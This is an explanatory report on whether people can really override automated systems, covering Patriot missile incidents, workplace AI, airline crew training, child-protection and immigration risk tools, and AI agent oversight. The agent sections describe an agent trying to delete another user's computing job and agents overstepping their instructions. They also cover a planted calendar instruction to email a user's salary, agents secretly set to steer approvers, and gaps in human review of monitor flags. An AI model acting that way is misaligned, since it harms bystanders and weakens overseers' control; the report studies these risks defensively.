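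The board found that the Army had trained operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

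These findings are much stronger evidence that the crew relied on the machine than that they deferred to one another. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little reason to doubt the classification and good reason to think that delay could kill them.

Rank played a larger part on 2 April, when Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. Paul Scharre, a former soldier, describes the sequence in his book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing by itself. When a false missile track appeared, the tactical director ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The crew complied, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at once without an order to fire.

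The standby rule was a sensible safeguard against the machine, but a superior's order removed it. Anyone in the cabin who knew the system's mode could have pointed out that "ready" now meant "fire", but they would have had to question that order within seconds, while a ballistic missile seemed to be on its way.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones. Almost a third of its alarms would then be for friendly aircraft, so crews would need to doubt even a very accurate system's alarms.

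The board recommended more operator oversight and control. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, warned that changing the system's mode would not be enough, because a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. But the Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles, and a rule that made crews hesitate could have let some of them through.

### Having to justify a departure

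Most workplaces put less pressure on people than a missile battery does, but they can still make it easier to agree than to object. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used every day. They distinguish three roles for such a system. An assistant supports someone whose job includes evaluating and overriding its output. An arbiter makes a decision that a worker must explain to somebody else. A manager directs the work or makes recommendations that people are expected to follow.

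The arbiter cases came from five bank employees whose software approved or refused loans. Customers asked them why a loan had been refused, but the employees often could not see the software's reasons. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or because of medical insurance problems. The managers thought the software had overlooked these circumstances, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result. Their seniority did not help, because the bank had given the decision to the software while leaving them accountable for it.

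In the manager cases, people formally had more freedom. A recruiting director said that his team usually went along with the software's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. After the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." As a director, he had the authority to choose another candidate, so the pressure came from having to explain disagreement but not agreement.

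A simple model shows how strong this pressure can be. Let p be a worker's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong. Let B be the blame she expects if she overrides a correct output, and F the blame if she follows a wrong one. Overriding is the safer choice for her only if:

(1 − p) × B < p × F, or p > B ÷ (B + F)

If a reviewer expects equal blame for accepting a wrong output and overriding a correct one, she will override whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If she expects four times as much blame for a bad override, she needs to be more than 80% sure that the output is wrong. Many of her well-founded doubts will fall below that level, and her employer won't hear about them.

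Workers may then resist in ways that do not correct anything. At a multinational chain, software assigned staff to their stations, and someone visited to check that they followed the assignments. One employee said they complied for a while after each visit, then went back to doing as they liked. He also wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar. Swapping places for one shift would not resolve his complaint, which was about how the software assigned people over time. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers in this position need to be able to see and challenge the pattern together.

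Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people can form expectations about an artificial agent's status from the name, voice or organisational role its designers gave it. They offer this as a question for research, but an employer who calls a scheduling program a "supervisor" needlessly risks adding to its standing.

The interviews explain why people hold back, but not how often they do. Each AI role was also studied in only one kind of work, so some of the apparent effect of the AI's role may come from differences between banking and shift work. An experiment that gave the same AI output to people of different ranks, and varied who had to justify what, would provide much stronger evidence.

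### Training people to speak and to listen

Since the early 1980s, airlines have tried to reduce deference with crew resource management, which trains crews in communication and teamwork. One common technique is a scripted challenge. In the version that *Speaking Up?* reproduces, the first officer says he is concerned, then that he is uncomfortable, and finally that the situation is unsafe. If the captain still does not respond, the first officer must take over the aircraft.

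With the script, a nervous person doesn't have to decide how blunt to be. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu found that when pilots corrected each other, first officers tended to hint while captains gave commands. A fixed phrase is harder to mistake for a passing remark. But the last step matters most, because it gives the junior pilot the authority to act. If a workplace copies the three sentences without that step, the superior can still ignore them.

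The evidence for the training is mixed. *Speaking Up?* credits it with bringing South Korean airlines' crash rates into line with those of less hierarchical countries, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other improvements made during the same period. GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, examined 169 major-airline accidents between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not correctly applied the principles of crew resource management. The training had therefore not solved the problem, but these figures do not show how many accidents it had prevented.

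Noort and colleagues found that captains and crews listened better after the training began, while the share of conversation that raised hazards fell. Both changes appeared only among airlines from countries where people are less accepting of unequal power. The fall in speaking up could partly reflect the training's success. If trained crews resolve more concerns in time, those flights land safely and don't appear in a collection of accident recordings.

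How crews are trained probably matters. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB has urged regulators to require role-play or simulator exercises, because lectures give first officers no practice in being assertive. The NTSB also wanted captains to learn a leadership style that supports first officers. Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Persistence of Safety Silence* that existing courses still do too little to make people feel safe enough to speak up.

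Training people not to over-rely on automation has had narrower success. In the experiment with two-person crews, instruction about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because people can learn to check an instruction when it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when the machine gives none.

### Separate checks and protected objections

The arithmetic of shared checking suggests a different remedy, in which each checker records a judgement before seeing the other's answer or the machine's, and ideally works from different information. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match follows the first part of this advice. A second inspector who sees only boards that a robot has already marked is not independent in this sense. The case for separate checks rests mainly on inference from experiments in which shared checking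 failed, so an organisation should test such checks with known errors before paying for them.

Making people accountable is cheaper, but it seems to work only if they accept the responsibility. In the 1998 simulator study, telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful to begin with, so an employer cannot expect the same result from writing accountability into a job description.

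Protecting people who object addresses the fears that crews report, above all fear of punishment. An employer could promise not to penalise an override made in good faith, even if the machine turns out to have been right. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff followed the software, which would bring B and F closer together. Surveys and interviews support this by showing that frightened people report staying silent more often, but they do not show how much a written promise reduces the fear.

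### The case for restraint

Encouraging objections also produces more mistaken ones. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when people ignore the software's plan, "it breaks everything for everyone else." Junior people can also be dangerously wrong. In a 2022 experiment that Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* summarises, inexperienced trainee pilots sometimes heard that the captain had decided to abandon a landing. In the most extreme scenarios, most of them insisted at least once on continuing to land.

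Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. One overseer catches half the errors and mistakenly overrides 1% of the correct outputs, so she corrects 10 errors and introduces about 10 new ones. If five such overseers could each override the system independently, they would correct about 19 errors and introduce about 48. Adding the other four is worthwhile only if an uncorrected error does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken override. That may well be true of a missile launch against an unidentified aircraft, but probably not of a shift schedule.

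Objections also cause delay, especially if each one halts the work while somebody considers it. Some employers therefore reserve overrides for senior staff, as when a child-protection office requires a supervisor's approval. This reduces mistaken overrides, but staff must again persuade a superior.

An organisation can avoid some of this trade-off by giving everyone the right to choose the safer action and fewer people the right to choose the riskier one. Many airlines let either pilot call for a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and tries again, and expect the other to comply. If a first officer calls for one unnecessarily, the airline loses some fuel and a few minutes. The first officer also does not have to prove that the captain has made a mistake. This arrangement works less well where neither choice is clearly safer, as in the Patriot cabin, where holding fire could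 have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

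## AI agents: when the user is also the overseer

People who use an AI agent usually both direct and monitor it themselves, whereas airline pilots divide flying and monitoring between them. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, for example by running code, searching files or sending messages. The user sets the task and benefits if the agent finishes it, but she also has to notice when it is about to do something harmful.

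### How an approval request works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. A user typed "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.

An approval request lets a person decide whether an agent's proposed action goes ahead. The model proposes an action by naming a tool, a target and the details. The software around the model checks the proposal against fixed rules, which normally allow harmless steps such as reading a file. For a riskier step, the software pauses and shows the command to the user, who can approve it once, tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind, or refuse.

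Since August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has made most of these decisions without the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans start in a mode in which a second model checks risky actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer method rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running without a screen, the program can't ask, so it ends the session. In October the company announced that most of its other apps would follow.

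### One person in three roles

When a user approves an agent's step in her own task, she is both requester and approver, roles that separation-of-duty rules keep apart. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that overseers not benefit from the output they approve, because the benefit gives them a reason not to intervene. In the case of the cancelled job, the user would have delayed her own work by refusing a step that might have destroyed a stranger's work.

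Mitchell and colleagues mainly question users' ability to oversee agents, rather than their motives. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse because users answer so many requests that they stop reading them, and because agents produce plans and actions faster than anyone can follow. They cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

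The evidence for approval fatigue is stronger than the evidence for the paper's larger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper's evidence of lasting damage to people's abilities comes partly from users' own reports and a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Neither measured whether anyone became worse at catching an agent's errors. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, in which developers count approvals given out of fatigue as successes and so train later agents to produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened.

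One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents act instead of returning pages for the user to judge, as a search engine does, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn to supervise them.

### People with more power than the user, or none

The user is only one of the people with a stake in what an agent does. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace authority from the user to the organisation that runs the agent, then to the agent and any helpers it starts, and then to the services that carry out its commands.

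| Person | Power over the action | What they could do about the cancelled job |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sets the task, approves or refuses steps | Refuse, if she notices that the name is wrong |
| Administrator | Sets limits for everyone in the organisation | Forbid agents to delete shared jobs |
| Owner of the computers | Accepts or rejects the final command | Reject deletions of other people's jobs |
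| Owner of the job | None | Complain afterwards |

An administrator can turn off Claude Code's automatic mode or ban specific actions in that mode, even when a user requests them. The user may still be able to leave the mode or run the command herself, so a ban restricts the agent more than the person. The owner of a service can refuse any command, but often has only a valid login to go on and can't tell whether the user asked for that particular action.

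When an agent's user is also its overseer, other people affected by its work depend on that user's care. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses automatic approval for all his own coding. When the agent reviews proposed code changes on his behalf, which affects other teams, he checks each review himself. This is a good habit, but his colleagues cannot require it.

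### What an approval screen must show

Surapani and colleagues argue that a screen that shows only "Allow this action?" is inadequate, because the user cannot see what authority she is granting. They want it to show the operation, the service, the details, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request, and the limits of what she originally permitted. She should also be able to narrow or edit the action, not just accept or refuse it.

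In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send her salary information to an outside address, and the agent proposes to look up her salary and email it. A busy user might approve a request that said only "Send email?" In the paper's design, the software blocks both steps because she permitted the agent only to read her calendar and the instruction came from an untrusted invitation. She then sees an explanation and can confirm the refusal, approve the action once, or narrow it. If she ignores the message, nothing is sent.

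The example shows what information matters but does not test whether people read it. A screen with all these details takes longer to check, so it is important to show fewer of them.

### Withdrawing permission and asking someone else

In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and the agent starts a helper that is allowed to spend up to $1,500. If she cancels during the search, the helper's authority to pay should end immediately, even if its login remains valid for another hour. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no standard mechanism for this. Stopping the main agent may leave its helpers running or a payment pending, so a user who presses "stop" may have less control than she thinks.

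Some decisions should not be left to the user. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a separate service that handles human decisions for all of an organisation's agents. Its rules determine when an agent must request a decision, which role must answer, what kind of answer that person can give, and how the request is sent, such as by chat or email. A large payment might go to a manager, and a regulatory question to a compliance officer. Because the rules are kept outside each agent, a team cannot quietly drop an approval step from its own software.

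The person the rules put in charge may not be the one who understands the problem. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) studied diaries from a chatbot project and interviewed eight experts. They found that authority to decide often shifted with people's expertise and their confidence in the output, not just their formal roles. A manager who receives a request therefore needs an easy way to consult the person who understands the problem or pass the decision to them.

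### How often users approve and interrupt

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. The figures on experience are from its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a period when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. A "turn" is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Behaviour in Claude Code | Figure |
|---|---|
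| Permission requests that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Users who have switched off requests or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with requests switched off | 25% |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for experienced ones |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

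A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed actions if 3% were bad. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate for plans does not show that people are better at spotting danger in them.

The rise in interruptions gives some support to the view that people adapt. Experienced users approve fewer steps in advance but seem to watch and step in when something goes wrong. But not every interruption contests the agent's work. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had received enough help.

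To measure what reviewers miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Adding the testers to the automatic check would have achieved very little. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

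These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to make the default. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the automatic check missed 17%. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a long series of routine approvals, but weaker evidence about careful review of a few important ones.

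Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Decisions reserved for people at AI companies

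AI companies now use agents to help build their next models, so the same conflict arises for whole organisations. The same company sets the task, gains from faster progress and checks the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call this process "handoff". They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, including for Anthropic and OpenAI. They distinguish between handing over the work, its review, and the decisions about what to do next. Companies have handed over decisions the least, and senior staff and safety committees still make the most consequential ones, such as whether to release a model.

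The paper proposes that companies tell governments which decisions they will always reserve for people. These could include approving large training runs, deploying a model inside the company, shutting agents down and weakening oversight of agents. Companies would also report every time an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

A decision reserved for a person may still be a formality if agents prepare the options and the person signs. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their agent had been secretly assigned to favour 86% of the time. This is worrying, although the figure alone does not show how many would have chosen that option anyway. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest giving approvers some deliberately flawed proposals and reporting the share they override. American airport security uses a similar test, inserting images of fictitious weapons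 into screeners' X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues accept that people who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results could overstate how well they normally catch flaws.

The list of reserved decisions would be the easiest of these measures to introduce and would give employees a clear rule to cite when an agent oversteps. It would not cover everything important, since a company could reserve large training runs for people while agents choose hundreds of smaller experiments that together set the direction of its research. The paper addresses this with a further question about how much computing power agents can allocate without approval. Reports of breaches are less dependable, because a company can report only the breaches it detects.

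Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising and approving the results. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. At that pace, if an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, people would take almost two years to read them.

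OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts for staff to review, according to IT Brief UK. Many of those came from the company's deliberate tests. In a later incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Fast review is of limited use if the reviewer cannot also stop the agent promptly.

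Neither company has published a test of its human reviewers comparable to the tests of its automatic monitors. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which. Outside access is also limited. METR's assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research is the most extensive independent one so far, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

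### Fewer approvals or a separate overseer

When a user approves everything, an organisation can improve oversight in two main ways. It can ask her for approval less often, or it can ask somebody else.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking users for approval less often by letting agents work freely within set limits, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and presenting related changes together for review. Surapani and colleagues would let agents read low-risk information without asking, but require fresh approval for payments, deletions, messages to outsiders, changes to permissions and the release of new software.

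Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of the benefit of fewer requests. Suppose that they raise a reviewer's detection rate from the late-session 5% to the early-session 17%. The change is worthwhile if the remaining requests include at least 29% of the dangerous actions, since 0.29 × 17% is about 5%. A poor filter could meet that threshold, but even if the filter selected every dangerous action, the reviewer would still approve 83% of them. The requests therefore also need to be better, for example by having the user write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. The estimate assumes that the number of requests, not the hours worked, causes the decline in detection.

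A separate overseer has less reason to approve, because she does not need the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend this separation, along with breaks and shifts. But she knows less about what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automatic check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A separate human overseer could easily make the same mistake. She would also tire if she had to review every step, and the user might pay less attention if someone else is checking.

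It is sensible to choose the overseer according to who would bear the harm. If an agent is rearranging the user's own files, she knows what she wants and would suffer any loss, so asking for her approval at a few well-chosen points is probably enough. If the agent could delete a colleague's computing job or customers' records, the decision should go to someone who answers to those people and gains nothing from finishing quickly. An AI company would need such a person to approve the release of a new model, but it may struggle to find an employee whose pay and prospects do not depend on the release.

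## Measuring whether people can really override

An organisation that has found the right overseer still needs to know whether her objections change anything. The most detailed field evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, its staff have seen a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate a family, and researchers have compared thousands of these decisions with the scores.

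### How the Allegheny hotline works

State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. For other reports, mostly of suspected neglect, hotline staff decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). These discretionary reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

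A call screener questions the caller and looks up the family's records. She then runs the screening tool, which uses county data such as earlier reports, court cases and time in jail to calculate a score from 1 to 20. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

The county changed the staff's roles when it introduced the tool. Screeners used to gather information for a supervisor, who made the decision. Now they recommend a decision, and the supervisor approves or changes it, as Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) explains.

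In Allegheny County, very high and very low scores set a default. The county's Department of Human Services described the rules in 2024, and *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) explains what it takes to depart from them.

| Protocol | When it applies | What the screener sees | Default | To depart from the default |
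|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 in the household | A label without the number | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve |
| Low-risk | Score of 1–12 and every child aged 7 or over | A label without the number | Do not investigate | No special approval |
| None | All other reports | The score | None | Does not arise |

It is therefore easier to override the software in favour of an investigation than against one. This helps protect children the score wrongly rated as safe, but an unnecessary investigation burdens a family.

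At first only the high scores set a default. The county added the low-risk protocol in November 2018, when it expected only 4% of reports to qualify, and widened it a year later. In late October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use.

### What 61% agreement means

Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff agreed with 61% of the tool's automatic flags for investigation. The county notes that these flags only set a default, though some researchers call them "mandatory". Staff departed from the default in the other 39% of cases, so supervisors evidently could override the tool and often did.

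Other counts give different rates. An early study that the county cites found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the flags, while two later studies found 34% and 37%. The counts cover different periods and types of report, so anyone who quotes an override rate should say which decisions it covers.

The 61% also overstates the tool's influence. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, applied the model to reports from before its introduction. Staff had investigated 58% of the reports it would have flagged, and after its introduction they investigated 71% of such reports. The flags therefore seem to have changed about 13 in 100 of these decisions, and in most of the rest staff would have agreed with the tool without seeing it.

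The override rate also does not show how hard it was to disagree, because a screener who gives in to the score records no override. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed screeners, and according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

### When the scores were wrong

From the tool's launch until February 2019, a software fault fed some wrong information into the model. It often entered a zero where the family's records contained something else. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records.

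De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. They compared the score staff saw with the score the model would have given with the right inputs. Most scores were correct or nearly so. When staff saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.

Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those the tool had flagged only because of the fault. Below the highest scores, an overestimate made no clear difference to their decisions.

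The investigators' findings support the staff's judgement. In the same 11–15 range, investigators arranged services for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen any scores, so they were not simply agreeing with them.

This is good evidence that staff did not follow the tool blindly. However, the researchers recalculated the scores later, when some records had changed, for example to name a different person as the suspected perpetrator. If investigations led to such changes, the families that staff had investigated could look riskier in hindsight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the fault.

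Staff also did not have to notice an error to decide correctly, because they could judge the family from the call and the records. They corrected many individual outputs while the fault continued for two and a half years. The tool did not display the information behind each score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying it might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

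### Differences by experience

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff who had never worked without the tool would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool arrived, with junior screeners, who had not, and with temporary staff. The last two columns of the table adjust for differences in the reports each group handled.

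| Group | Screeners | Share of reports | Rise in investigation rate per extra point of score | Rise when the score was too low (unflagged reports) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 41% | 0.8 percentage points | 13.8 percentage points |
| Junior | 16 | 34% | 1.1 percentage points | 14.8 percentage points |
| Temporary | 49 | 25% | 0.7 percentage points | 14.0 percentage points |

Junior screeners followed the score somewhat more closely, but the groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to scores that were too low. Screeners therefore do not seem to need experience working without the tool to catch this kind of error, at least while new staff can still see the records and learn from experienced colleagues.

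Senior screeners also recommended more investigations at every score. This does not show that they were better or worse at the job. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, and Cheng and Chouldechova could not measure the quality of decisions because they did not know which children had been at risk.

### Racial disparities

Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children. They measured how the gap changed after the tool was introduced, using more than 100,000 reports from 2010 to 2020. This design assumes that, without the tool, the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel.

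| Outcome | Gap before the tool | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all discretionary reports | 10.9 percentage points | 2.0 points (19%) |
| Investigation, similar reports with equal scores | 5.9 points | 2.7 points (46%) |
| Investigation, highest scores | 10.6 points | 8.8 points (83%) |
| Removal from home after an investigation | 4.3 points | 3.1 points (73%) |

The gap narrowed most at the highest scores, where the tool made investigation the default and a supervisor had to approve any exception. Much of that narrowing came from more investigations of white children. Making overrides harder therefore appears to have reduced unequal treatment, a fair objection to the view that more discretion is always better.

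Two of the three researchers built the tool, but other evidence supports their finding. A separate evaluation in Allegheny County found that the gap in investigations fell by 32%, and a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, found a 50% fall. Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant link between race and screening decisions once they accounted for the software fault and the details of each report.

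A smaller gap does not show that the decisions were right. Equal scores mean equal risk only if the county's records are equally informative about both groups, and past discrimination may have affected those records. Rittenhouse and colleagues do not claim that families were better off.

### Overrides in immigration detention

Supervisors at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could also override a risk tool that recommended whether to detain or release migrants. The government introduced the tool in 2012 partly to reduce detention, as Koulish and Evans explain in *Punishing with Impunity* (2022). Staff often overrode it, mostly to treat migrants more harshly.

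Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Officers and supervisors could object in writing to the tool's assessment, and supervisors could then decide differently.

| Version of the tool | Objections to a "low security risk" rating | Objections to a "high security risk" rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use after the 2012 election | 32.6% | 17.8% |
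| 6.3, in use before the 2016 election | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Koulish and Calvo attribute the rise in agreement partly to changes in the tool. The government kept changing it to reduce dissent, using 19 versions in this period, and the tool moved closer to what the staff already wanted. An auditor who saw only that objections had become rarer might instead conclude that staff had learned to trust the tool, or that managers had made it harder to object.

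Politics also affected the rate. As the 2016 election approached, the rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although the version of the tool stayed the same. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers objected to 26% of low-risk ratings over the 44 days around that date, but to 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. These daily rates are based on only about 115 cases each, but the tool's accuracy can hardly have changed overnight.

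Koulish and Calvo interpret the pattern as a punitive bias. Some officers may instead have known something the tool did not take into account, and the data cannot rule this out in individual cases. But this does not easily explain the sudden rise.

In 2017, ICE changed its risk assessment tool so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman) found that releases then fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers could still choose release, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. An officer's power to override the tool therefore depended on whether she wanted to detain or release someone, which a single override rate would not show.

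### Two people with the same override rate

Suppose that software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Two people in different roles each review all of them and override 50. Every override takes effect, and overriding a wrong output always corrects it. The number of errors left is:

errors left = original errors − errors caught + correct outputs spoiled

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
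|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| First role | 50 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Second role | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

Both people override 5% of outputs, but one adds 30 errors and the other removes 30. If all errors do equal harm, a reviewer helps only when more than half of her overrides are right. If leaving an error in place did five times as much harm as changing a correct output to a wrong one, even the person who adds 30 errors would do slightly more good than harm.

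Now suppose each override needs a supervisor's approval. A discerning supervisor approves 90% of justified overrides and 20% of unjustified ones. An undiscerning supervisor approves 30% of each.

| Reviewer | Errors left if she acts alone | With a discerning supervisor | With an undiscerning supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First role | 80 | 49 | 59 |
| Second role | 20 | 16 | 41 |

A supervisor who can tell good objections from bad ones improves the results with both good and poor reviewers. A supervisor who cannot tell them apart limits the harm done by a poor reviewer but wastes most of a good reviewer's work. An organisation should therefore test the supervisor as well as the reviewers who bring objections to her.

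Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for oversight. At the lowest, a person can take over when the system fails. At the next, she can identify errors and decide whether to intervene. At the highest, the person and system together do better than either would alone. The person in the second role does better with the software than it does alone, but the pair meets the highest standard only if she makes more than 20 errors when she works without it. Few organisations measure how people perform without the software, because they would have to take it away from some of their staff.

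A high agreement rate is no better as a measure of the software's influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) draws on word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing reports and risk scores. The caseworkers ignored middling scores. When an extreme score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to the past. When a score matched their decision, it had often played little part in that decision.

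A technical limitation allowed a more direct test in a county in the western United States, where the software could display scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the two using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, had no such effect at higher risk, and mattered less over time. This method measures how much a tool changes decisions without counting overrides, but it does not show whether the changes were right.

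### Tests for each role

An organisation can learn more by creating situations in which someone should object and tracking what happens. The tests below cover different steps, from noticing an error to correcting it, so passing one does not make up for failing another.

| Test | Whom to test | What it measures | How it can mislead | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Front-line reviewers, and supervisors who approve overrides | Whether they tell wrong outputs from right ones | People who expect a test look harder, or the errors are too obvious | They miss more serious errors than the agreed limit, or spoil so many correct outputs that they do net harm |
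| Timed stop drills | Anyone with a right to halt the system | Time from the first sign of danger to a safe state | Staff know about the drill, or it takes place on a quiet, fully staffed shift | Any drill that ends after the last safe moment |
| Tracing a refusal | Anyone who may reject or veto an output | Whether the action really stays blocked | The sample contains only refusals that somebody recorded | The action goes ahead without a decision by someone entitled to reverse the refusal |
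| Unanswered escalations | Supervisors and others who must answer | Whether a decision arrives while it is still useful | Automatic replies count as answers, or staff have given up asking | A request expires and the default causes harm that an answer could have prevented |
| Recorded reasons | Reviewers, and the people who maintain the system | What people dispute and whether anyone acts on it | People choose the quickest option on a menu or invent a reason afterwards | The same well-founded complaint keeps returning and nobody investigates it |
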